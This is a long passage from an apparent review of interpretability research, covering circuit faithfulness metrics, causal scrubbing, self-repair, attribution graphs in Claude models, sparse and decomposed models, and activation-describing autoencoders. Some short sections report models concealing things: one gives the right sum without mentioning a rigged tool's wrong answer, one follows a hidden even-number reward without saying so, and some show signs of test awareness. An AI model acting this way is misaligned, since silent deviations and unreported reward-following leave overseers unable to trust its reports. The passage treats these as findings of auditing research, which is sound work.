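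Scores can also exceed 100%. If researchers leave the negative name movers out of the circuit and ablate them, these heads no longer reduce the preference for the right name, which may then rise above the full model's. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 348% for one circuit and 7% for another. A higher score is not always better, because the circuit that scores 348% lacks parts that normally restrain the behaviour.

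The score depends on what replaces the ablated activations. Zero is the simplest choice, but later parts of the network may rely on a typical value that is far from zero. An average over many prompts avoids this problem, but it keeps whatever those prompts have in common. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over the sentences with three different names, because an average over sentences like the one about Mary and John would still have contained the information that a name was repeated. Another option, called resampling, uses the activation from a single other prompt.

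Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the name-picking circuit in several ways. Replacing activations with resampled ones gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, though the difference was statistically clear only when they ablated whole heads. Ablating heads at every word position, instead of only where the circuit didn't use them, also lowered the score. Ablating connections between heads, rather than whole heads, raised it substantially. The version closest to the circuit's description, which specifies particular connections at particular positions, had a median score well above 100%. Miller et al. also reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method.

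These choices partly determine what the circuit is supposed to explain. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit should have been clear. One of its connections carries only the positions of the words, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero (zero ablation) destroys this information, but resampling preserves it, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. Earlier researchers had judged three automatic search methods against the zero-ablation circuit and found them imperfect, but all three were perfect when judged against the resampling circuit. In GPT-2, zero ablation similarly tests for the parts that determine whether a name is needed at all, while averaging leaves that information in place.

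Averages over prompts can hide large errors. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's total of 4.5 by the model's total of 5 gives a score of 90%, but the circuit recovers 75% of the preference on the first prompt and 150% on the second. Averaging those two percentages would give 112.5%, so the score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. The name-picking circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Miller and colleagues found that its scores varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent.

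Faithfulness scores can also rank circuits incorrectly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested the rankings by editing known circuits to make alternatives of equal size, then comparing the circuits' faithfulness with their behaviour on new prompts. On the name task, faithfulness misranked circuits in 33.9% of one set of comparisons when the researchers replaced activations with averages, and in 3.9% when they used zeros. Resampling also caused errors, and some of the wrongly preferred circuits performed substantially worse. This is a particular problem for automatic searches, which choose the highest-scoring circuit.

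### Causal scrubbing

A faithfulness score tests which parts belong to a circuit but not what they do. Wang and colleagues could have misdescribed what every head does and still have reported 87%. In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a stricter test that also checks the description of what each part does. It came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation whose researchers had also found the name-picking circuit.

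Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a network by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right, then measuring how well the network still performs. Suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher claims that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C and the third number don't matter. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number greater than 3, so if the explanation is right, replacing A's activation on one input with its activation on the other shouldn't hurt performance. C's activation could come from any input. Causal scrubbing makes all such swaps at once, working back from the output to the inputs. A more detailed explanation permits more swaps, so it has more ways to fail the test.

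Redwood first tried the method on two small models. For the induction heads in a two-layer model, the standard account recovered only 35% of performance. The researchers raised this to 86% by adding details, for example that the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one. For a model that checks whether brackets balance, their full explanation recovered 72%. This figure makes the explanation sound better than it was, because zero on the scale was the confident original model's loss against shuffled labels, which is much worse than guessing. The scrubbed model's loss was 1.22, while a program that ignored the brackets and always gave the same probability could have achieved 0.57.

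Variengien, who helped find the name-picking circuit, later tested it with causal scrubbing. The circuit recovered 50% of the model's preference for the right name, and 22% when the explanation also specified more of the routes between the input and the heads. This test was harsher than the one that gave 87% because it used resampling and followed particular routes through the circuit, whereas the earlier test let a head receive useful information from any other head in the circuit. Variengien still thought the circuit was one of the best short descriptions available, but concluded that many other routes matter.

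One commenter worried that causal scrubbing is too strict. Another person replied that an explanation implies certain swaps will do no harm, so if they do harm, the explanation is wrong as stated. That is persuasive, but it doesn't establish how wrong an explanation is when it scores 50%. One of the method's inventors admitted misjudging this, and proposed asking what people can do with an explanation, such as construct inputs that fool the model. The name-picking circuit did fairly well by that standard. Redwood nevertheless stopped interpretability research a few months later, partly because of these results.

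A wrong explanation can also pass the test. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a program that adds up a list of numbers but always gets an answer 2 too high. The last number is always 1 or −1. Suppose someone wrongly claims the program ignores it. Scrubbing tests this by replacing the last number with a random 1 or −1. The error stays at 2 half the time, falls to 0 a quarter of the time, and rises to 4 the other quarter. The average error is still 2, so the false explanation gets a perfect score. Comparing results example by example would reveal the mistake.

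Vague explanations are also hard to refute. If someone claims only that part of a network sorts a list, testing that claim can't show which sorting method it uses. Two methods may agree on every test input but differ on others, so the explanation should reassure us no more than if we knew the network used the most dangerous method that fits it.

### When other parts compensate

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers by accident. They switched off all three ordinary name movers, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over the copying. Wang and colleagues suggested that the model learned to have backups because parts of it were randomly switched off during training.

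*The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes such self-repair from erasure, which can also leave the output unchanged after an ablation. Suppose one part writes the value x and a later part adds f, so the output is x + f. If f always equals −x, the later part erases whatever the first one writes, and the output is zero before and after the first part is ablated. If f is normally zero but supplies the missing value when x disappears, the output is x both times, and the first part produced it before the ablation. Researchers who record only that the output didn't change can't tell these cases apart, so they also have to check whether it was zero or x.

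Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, so it isn't limited to sentences about Mary and John. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from prompt to prompt, sometimes overshooting the original effect. One cause is that the model rescales the residual stream before it computes its answer, so removing one contribution changes the size of all the others. Small groups of neurons also contribute to the repair.

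A high faithfulness score doesn't show that researchers have found the backups. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers, and it was about as faithful as the full circuit. They therefore proposed testing completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and comparing the damage. The full circuit did well when they removed random heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the combination of heads that would produce the largest gap, the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, or 87% of the model's original preference.

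*Sparse Transformer* (2026) found similar gaps in a model built as a test bed for interpretability. Circuits of 20 neurons reproduced at least 95% of the model's probability for the right word in 14 of 16 cases. But when the researchers removed the circuits, five of the 16 predictions kept more than a fifth of their original probability, which suggests that other pathways support the same word.

Researchers who want to know how GPT-2 normally picks a name can leave out the backup parts, provided they say so, but researchers who want to disable a dangerous behaviour have to include them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds that parts outside a circuit may handle unusual cases, which a test on typical prompts would miss. Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring a part's direct effect on the output and by removing parts in groups, though they can't try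 every group.

### Interventions that open a new pathway

Swapping whole heads is fairly coarse, so researchers also swap activations along a single direction, hoping to isolate one feature. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a swap can change the model's answer as expected without using the pathway that normally produces that answer.

Their simplest example is a network that outputs the number it receives. It turns the input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as twice the second plus the third. The output therefore always equals the third number. The first number is not used, and the second would affect the output if it were not always zero.

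Suppose the input is 2, so the hidden numbers are (2, 0, 2). A researcher swaps in the activation for an input of 6, which is (6, 0, 6), but only along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally. This splits the difference of 4 in the first number equally between the first two, giving (4, 2, 2). The output is then 2 × 2 + 2 = 6, the same as for an input of 6. The researcher might conclude that the direction carries the input, although the network never uses it for that.

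Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They looked for a direction that encodes which of the two names came first, information the name movers use to choose between them. They searched in an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found unimportant, using a method that trains a direction to change the answer as much as possible. Swapping along the direction they found cut the preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the portion of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. If the direction carried the information, removing that portion should have made no difference. Swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference. The method could even find a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers.

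A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Swapping along it reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model favoured the wrong name on average. With the apparently irrelevant portion removed, the swap still reduced the preference by 127.5%. The residual stream is safer to search because everything the earlier layers contribute at that position must pass through it.

The illusion may also explain why researchers had earlier been able to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by changing a layer where the tower's real location didn't seem to be stored. According to Makelov and colleagues, such an edit can create a pathway for the new answer, so its success doesn't show where the original fact was stored.

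The MLP layer may really contain two representations of the names' order that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because almost every MLP layer between two communicating parts would need such a pair. They also acknowledge that in their three-number network, a change of axes makes the illusory direction the one that carries the input. In GPT-2, the same change would require mixing activations from different components, so the distinction between illusory and real directions is less arbitrary there.

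### Several explanations that pass the same test

Even a careful test may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they intervened on a network, several algorithms matched it, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network.

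Logic gates show how two interpretations of a circuit can fit the same activations. Suppose a neuron's output is high when both its inputs are high, and low otherwise. If a researcher reads high as "true" and low as "false", the neuron computes AND. If the researcher reads low as "true" and high as "false", it computes OR, because the output is low whenever at least one input is low.

Finding several circuits is less worrying when the network really contains duplicates. Wang and colleagues describe a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and needs only one to succeed. Either circuit alone is faithful, but the correct explanation includes both. Duplication can't reconcile two algorithms that assign different computations to the same part, however.

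*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) measures the overlap between two equally faithful circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 20 would score 20/180, or about 11%. The title of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests a more hopeful view, that different sets of connections may be versions of one procedure. In that study, each of 75 circuits did better than 100 random sets of connections of the same size. The circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, but beating random sets does not show that a circuit is unique.

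A broad description of a circuit may be more stable than an exact list of its connections. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) cites evidence that the broad structure of circuits stays consistent during training and across model sizes. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* found that researchers could remove 20% of the connections from two published circuits with little effect. The claim that some heads detect the repeated name and others copy the remaining one might therefore hold under a different method even if the list of 26 heads changes.

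Méloux and colleagues could list every explanation only because their networks were tiny. Nobody can do this for a large model, so it is unclear whether more or fewer explanations would pass the tests on a richer task. Testing explanations in several ways should eliminate some, and researchers can directly compare two explanations that make different predictions about new inputs.

### Mappings that can fit anything

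Researchers use a method called causal abstraction to test whether a network carries out an algorithm. They map the algorithm's variables to activations in the network, change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the two still agree. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm.

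If the mapping between a network and its proposed explanation is flexible enough, the mapping can do the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Similarly, someone who can choose a new key for every letter of a coded text can decode it into any message of the same length, so the message comes from the key.

Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, which treat a variable as a direction or a small set of directions in the activations. The theorem doesn't invalidate their results, but it does mean that they depend on the assumption that networks store information linearly, which the test can't confirm. If the assumption is wrong, a linear mapping could miss a variable that the network uses. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for a better match.

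As with saliency maps and sparse autoencoders, researchers can at least repeat the test on a network with random weights, to see how much of a match comes from the mapping.

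## How far circuit explanations reach in large models

The name-picking circuit explains how a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters completes one kind of sentence. The largest models have thousands of times as many parameters and can do far more. Researchers have tried to close this gap by tracing how a large model produces a single answer, training models whose circuits are simple from the start, splitting a model's weights into small pieces, and having AI systems do the analysis. So far, the methods that have been applied to the largest models explain the least about how those models compute their answers.

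### Tracing one answer

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's production models, arrived at particular answers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which produces a diagram called an attribution graph.

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding the activations it receives, it predicts the output of the model's MLP parts. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If x(k) is the residual stream at layer k, the features' activations a(k) and the predicted MLP output ŷ(k) are

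a(k) = JumpReLU(E(k)x(k))

ŷ(k) = D(1,k)a(1) + D(2,k)a(2) + … + D(k,k)a(k).

Training sets the matrices E and D to keep the prediction error low and most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

When researchers replaced the MLP parts of a small 18-layer model with the transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts, which excluded those on which the model was very confident. That is too inaccurate for studying individual answers. For each prompt, they therefore add the transcoder's errors back as unexplained "error nodes" and keep the original attention patterns. These corrections guarantee that the resulting replacement model gives the same output as the original, so the matching output is no evidence that the features are right.

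With attention fixed, a feature's input is the sum of contributions from earlier parts of the attribution graph. Each contribution from an earlier feature is that feature's activation multiplied by a weight. Suppose a feature for "ends in 6" contributes 0.6 and one for "ends in 9" contributes 0.5 to a third feature, which activates only when its input exceeds 0.8. The third feature then activates only when both are present. These contributions appear as arrows in the graph. Even a short prompt can have millions of them, so a program removes the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

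The graph for "36+59=" in Haiku shows several calculations running in parallel. To find the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which promotes answers ending in 5. Other features estimate the sum at somewhere around 92. Together, these calculations favour 95.

To test this, the researchers reversed the activations of one group of features at a time. When they reversed the "ends in 6" features, the model answered 98. That was still about the right size, and its last digit was the one 9 + 9 would give. But reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The graph correctly separated the two calculations, but it couldn't reliably predict the exact answer when one of them was disrupted.

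Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the same method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to show that Haiku can plan a rhyme. When the first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line. Changing those features at the line break changed the final word, while the same change at other positions had no effect. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

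### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they say that even those examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Anthropic, understanding the circuits also took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of a few dozen words.

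Fixing the attention patterns creates the largest gap. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces its answer, "B", to the letter B next to the correct option. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information affects the answer by directing attention to the right option. Anthropic later added a way to break down attention. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) credit this method with progress but note that it doesn't usually produce simple circuits, because the computation is spread over many attention heads.

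Error nodes can also hide the important part of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled letters, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal. This is a serious limitation for safety work, since people trying to get past a model's safeguards often write strange prompts.

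The gap seems to widen as models grow. The transcoder for the 18-layer model had an error of about 11.5% with 10 million features, while the one for Haiku had an error of 21.7% with 30 million. The interventions are also a fairly lenient test, because researchers usually change whole groups of features and check only whether the effects go in the expected direction. In a more detailed comparison, the replacement model and the real one responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew over later layers.

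According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the method. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) presents an open library for making the graphs, tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

### Training models to be simple inside

Gao and colleagues avoid needing a replacement model by training networks with very few connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

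They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that gave the right answer a probability of roughly 86%, with the rest of the model held at its average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

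The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Its four main components have only 41 connections to the whole network, so someone might find this circuit without knowing the task beforehand. That would be much harder for the circuit that counts how deeply lists are nested, because its six main channels have 283 connections.

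The counting circuit measures nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If that is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score, because the explanation predicted an error that researchers would otherwise have had little reason to look for.

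However, they interpreted only three of the 20 circuits by hand, and chose those three because they seemed simple. They also say full confidence would require a form of causal scrubbing.

These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Making them wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved their ability and interpretability. But the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

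The method's value for large models therefore depends on whether findings from sparse models transfer to ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer one, with bridges that translate activations between them. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to use the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models share some structure, but the tests covered only two signals in a tiny model.

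*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this isn't true of ordinary models. Even if both kinds of model use similar procedures, an ordinary model may store them in a form much harder to read. Gao and colleagues suggest using bridges on one important behaviour at a time, such as deception, which would take far fewer resources than explaining a whole frontier model.

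### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary trained model and splits its weights into simple pieces. Linsefors relied on this method when she argued that MLP neurons probably don't contain superposition. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The first piece measures how far an activation x points along v₁ and outputs u₁ scaled by that amount. Each piece reads one direction and writes one direction. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can also describe computations on overlapping features.

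A matrix can be split like this in endless ways, most of which would be meaningless. Training looks for a split in which the pieces add up to the original weights and the model needs only a few of them for any one token. Removing the others, fully or partly and in any combination, must not change the output much. This last requirement stops the method from producing overly narrow pieces. If it replaced one real mechanism with ten specialised versions, each used for a different kind of input, switching the nine supposedly unnecessary versions back on would make their combined output far too large, and the model would produce wrong outputs.

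*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes a method that removes random combinations of pieces, and applies it to small models. The version in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) looks for the combinations whose removal does the most damage. The paper uses it to decompose a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and the model needed about 205 of them at each position in a text. Giving the method room for eight times as many pieces barely changed the number in use, whereas transcoders used nearly all the extra room for new features.

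Many pieces have clear roles. For example, one responds to the word "it" and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Most attention pieces are spread over several heads, which may be one reason researchers struggle to find clean circuits made of whole heads. As a proof of concept, researchers also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts words about emotions.

To measure how much the pieces explain, they compared the decomposed model with earlier stages of the original model's training.

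| What the researchers keep | Loss | Share of the original training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed pieces and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Roughly the needed pieces alone | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8% to 12% |

The pieces that supposedly don't matter for a given token therefore still contribute something. Deliberate attacks showed this more clearly. When a program had 20 steps to search for the most damaging combination of unneeded pieces, the model still wrote text that made some sense. With 160 steps or more, its predictions became very inaccurate. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every possible attack, so this failure doesn't prove that their pieces are wrong. But it does mean that nobody should treat the unneeded pieces as irrelevant under all conditions.

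### Having AI do the work

Reading 10,000 pieces could take a person months, and a large model would have many more. AI agents already do much of this reading, as they did in Goodfire's work on neurons. In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced that it had 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations from its community. A collection this large is useful for searching, but its size doesn't show how many of the explanations are correct.

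Automating the study of circuits is harder, because an agent has to explain how the parts work together. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes an early attempt to automate reading attribution graphs. Its evidence comes from short factual prompts in Gemma 2 2B, a small model, and the paper doesn't cover how the model computes its attention patterns.

Researchers have studied much larger models by using AI to describe their activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025), by Karvonen and colleagues, introduces language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Researchers train these oracles partly on questions with known answers, such as which words came just before or after an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders don't need known answers, because the model that writes the descriptions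 is rewarded for how accurately a second model can rebuild the activations from them.

This training fails if both models start as plain copies of the original, because the model that writes the descriptions produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train the models on Claude-written summaries of the preceding text. After this stage, the second model can typically recover 30–40% of the variation in the activations from the descriptions, and further training raises this to 60–80%. Recovery was lower for Claude Opus 4.6 than for two smaller models, although its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they contained known information.

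Two models trained this way could develop a private code that only looks like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, changed their order and translated them into French. The second model rebuilt the activations almost as well as before, so it was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the words.

The method has led to discoveries that people could confirm. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a Russian speaker despite the English messages. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the answer in the original language.

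In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to give 492 as the answer to a sum. The model used the tool but reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph, which is a slower method, confirmed this and showed that the model paid more attention to its own answer than to the tool's.

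### Descriptions that are partly invented

The descriptions also contain many false claims. For example, one wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that further training did not reduce the rate of such errors. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But the researchers could establish these results only for claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Auditors are usually more interested in claims about what the model believes or intends, and there is no text to check those against.

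Even a true description of an activation may add nothing new. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might infer the nearby text from an activation and then answer from that text alone. Even if its answers were excellent, a person would learn just as much by reading the transcript.

Hidden words are one way to test this. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used 12 models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The descriptions contained the word at 14% to 27% of positions, although the autoencoders had been trained only on the original models. The autoencoders couldn't have copied the word from the models' text, but they might have guessed it from the hints. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) also found that the method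 works on lightly retrained copies. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest of the four models they tested.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes tests closer to real audits, in which the model Qwen3-8B had to infer facts such as an essay writer's native language. Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essay, so the descriptions revealed knowledge that it couldn't otherwise report. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did very well on the native-language question from the essay alone. An auditor with a strong model to read transcripts may therefore gain less from the descriptions.

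A harder test was to explain why the model had made a mistake. Bazzani and Mossing showed the model 30 questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. They then removed the last mark and asked again to determine whether the mark had caused the error. During the first 100 rounds of training, the descriptions got better at identifying errors caused by the mark, but neither the next 400 rounds nor several improvements to the method helped further. They also cite a study in which these autoencoders and other methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Investigators often need to make such predictions, and an account of the mechanism should help them.

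Useful information can even be lost as reconstruction improves. On two of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, scores fell late in training while reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding claims that a judge model could confirm made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague and hedged.

The most disputed descriptions suggest that a model is aware of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found more of these descriptions during tests than in real use, and fewer when they made the tests more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the same pattern would appear if the activation represented only that a prompt looked artificial or was formatted like a benchmark. This is a good objection because recognising an unusual format is different from believing that someone is running a test.

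Another of their experiments gives better evidence that a description can capture what influences a model. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They edited the description of one activation, changing "reward" to "penalty", and converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's activations made it give odd numbers much more often, while random changes had less effect. The edit mentioned only the reward, so it probably altered something that the model used to choose a number. But a similar edit to the plan for a rhyme worked only about half the time.

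### Comparing size and completeness

Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but they are certainly far larger than the networks that researchers have decomposed or trained to be sparse.

| Approach | Largest models reached | How much it explains | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs | Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the computation, on about a quarter of prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Change groups of features and check the effects |
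| Weight-sparse training | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Small circuits for 20 simple tasks, three of them interpreted by hand | Average out everything else, then remove the circuit |
| Parameter decomposition | 67 million parameters | The whole model, at the level it reached after 8% to 27% of its training | Remove unneeded pieces at random or in the most damaging combination |
| Descriptions in words | Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 | 60% to 80% of the variation in one layer's activations, in models up to Opus 4.6 | Rebuild the activation and confirm findings by other methods |

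The percentages can't be used to rank the methods because they measure different things. The 60% to 80% range is for the contents of one layer, while the 8% to 27% range is for the computation of a whole model, which is much harder to reproduce.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared parameter decomposition and transcoders more directly by applying both to the same 67-million-parameter model. When they replaced all four MLP layers at once, the decomposition damaged the model's predictions less than the transcoders did for the same number of active parts. But transcoders normally learn to imitate each layer, while the decomposition learns to preserve the model's final output. When the researchers trained both for the same goal, the decomposition no longer had a consistent advantage, although it held up better when they evaluated it on a different goal. Its initial advantage therefore came at least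 partly from its training goal, not only from splitting weights instead of activations.

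## Publishing unfinished findings and how they are received

Interpretability researchers publish much of their work as blog posts, forum posts and short notes, often before anyone outside the team has checked it. DeepMind's argument for pragmatic interpretability, ARC's AlgZoo and Cammarata's essay on neurons all appeared this way. Some people think that informal notes speed up a young field and that hiding how messy the research was misleads readers. Others think readers ignore labels such as "preliminary" and repeat the strongest claims without them.

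### Formats for informal results

Anthropic's interpretability team publishes collections of short pieces called *Circuits Updates*. In the June 2026 issue, the team said that some items came from projects it expected to write more about, while others were minor points that would probably never become papers. It asked readers to treat the results like a colleague sharing thoughts for a few minutes at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper".

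People at a lab meeting know the speaker, can interrupt with questions, and will probably hear if the result later turns out to be wrong. Someone who finds the same remarks through a search engine two years later has none of these advantages.

The notes are informal but careful. For example, the June item on turn-averaged autoencoders had an editor and summarised a longer paper with more experiments. Other items give opinions. In *The Next Five Hurdles*, a 2024 note, Olah recalled that a year earlier he would have called superposition the field's most important problem. He thought researchers had since made very significant progress on it, so he reviewed the obstacles that remained. Few research papers have room for a change of mind like this, but it is useful to anyone choosing a project.

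Google DeepMind's interpretability team publishes similar progress updates. In its March 2025 report on sparse autoencoder probes, the team described its disappointing result and the questions it had failed to settle. A team that had to turn this work into a polished paper might reasonably have dropped it.

Individual researchers often put an "epistemic status" at the top of a post, a line or two about how much work went into it or how confident they are. According to its status note, *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* took about 12 hours to write, would otherwise not have been published, and was a failed experiment in writing something brief and unpolished like the DeepMind and Anthropic updates. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) described their post as a preliminary research report and asked for feedback. Readers can learn from labels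 like these how much effort to assume, or that more work is coming, but not which claim is most likely to be wrong.

### Whether early release helps

The best argument for early release is that other people can start checking sooner, since peer review at a conference usually takes months. After Goodfire published its measurements of neurons on 10 November 2026, inneratom-ai repeated one of them on 23 models within weeks and pointed out that the original had left a group of neurons out of the count.

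Reporting failures also gives readers a more accurate idea of how often a method works. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Someone who saw only their published examples, all successes, would probably have guessed a much higher share.

The argument against early release is that people usually share a sentence or a number from a document without the label that marks the document as unfinished. One critic of research on sparse autoencoders granted that the researchers had carefully explained how much remained to be done. The critic still thought that unqualified statements about finding interpretable features in large models had contributed to a belief, among the public and in government, that interpretability was solved or certain to be solved. Such a statement can be true and still mislead people who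 take "interpretable features" to mean that researchers understand the model.

Negative findings turn into slogans too. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, a forum user asked for a simple explanation of the news that "SAE = dead salmon". The slogan suggests that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find meaning where there is none, like the brain scan in which neuroscientists found apparent activity in a dead salmon because they had deliberately omitted a standard statistical correction. It leaves out the evidence that SAE latents become more abstract in the later layers of trained networks but not of random ones. One person replied that the field might have gone astray, but not for any of the reasons in the paper behind the news.

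Specialists can also come to treat a tentative claim as established. In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues offered superposition as a possible explanation for what they saw in a few neurons. Cammarata now writes that these examples convinced much of the field, himself included. By October 2026, an IBTimes UK headline described him as the researcher who "Helped Prove AI Was a Tangled Black Box". He and his colleagues hadn't proved this, but their article started a research programme, and later studies, including Elhage and colleagues' work on small networks, supported the hypothesis with evidence that didn't depend on those examples.

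Supporters of early release are largely thinking of specialists, who can judge how far to trust a rough note and may save months by reading it. Critics are largely thinking of the public, who usually can't make that judgment. Researchers who post a note online can't choose who reads it.

### The wording of Cammarata's essay

Cammarata's essay reached both kinds of reader within days of its release on 15 October 2026. He calls it an informal research essay and working hypothesis above the title, and "A working hypothesis" appears again beside his name. The title between these labels, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is unqualified. So is the claim in the summary under the title that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. The summary then adds more cautiously that the outlook for the field "may be" far better than researchers thought.

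The label "working hypothesis" covers claims with very different support. The result for the retrained image classifier held at every size he tried, the audits of language models were preliminary, and the outlook for the field is a forecast. Readers still have to work out which of these the label applies to most.

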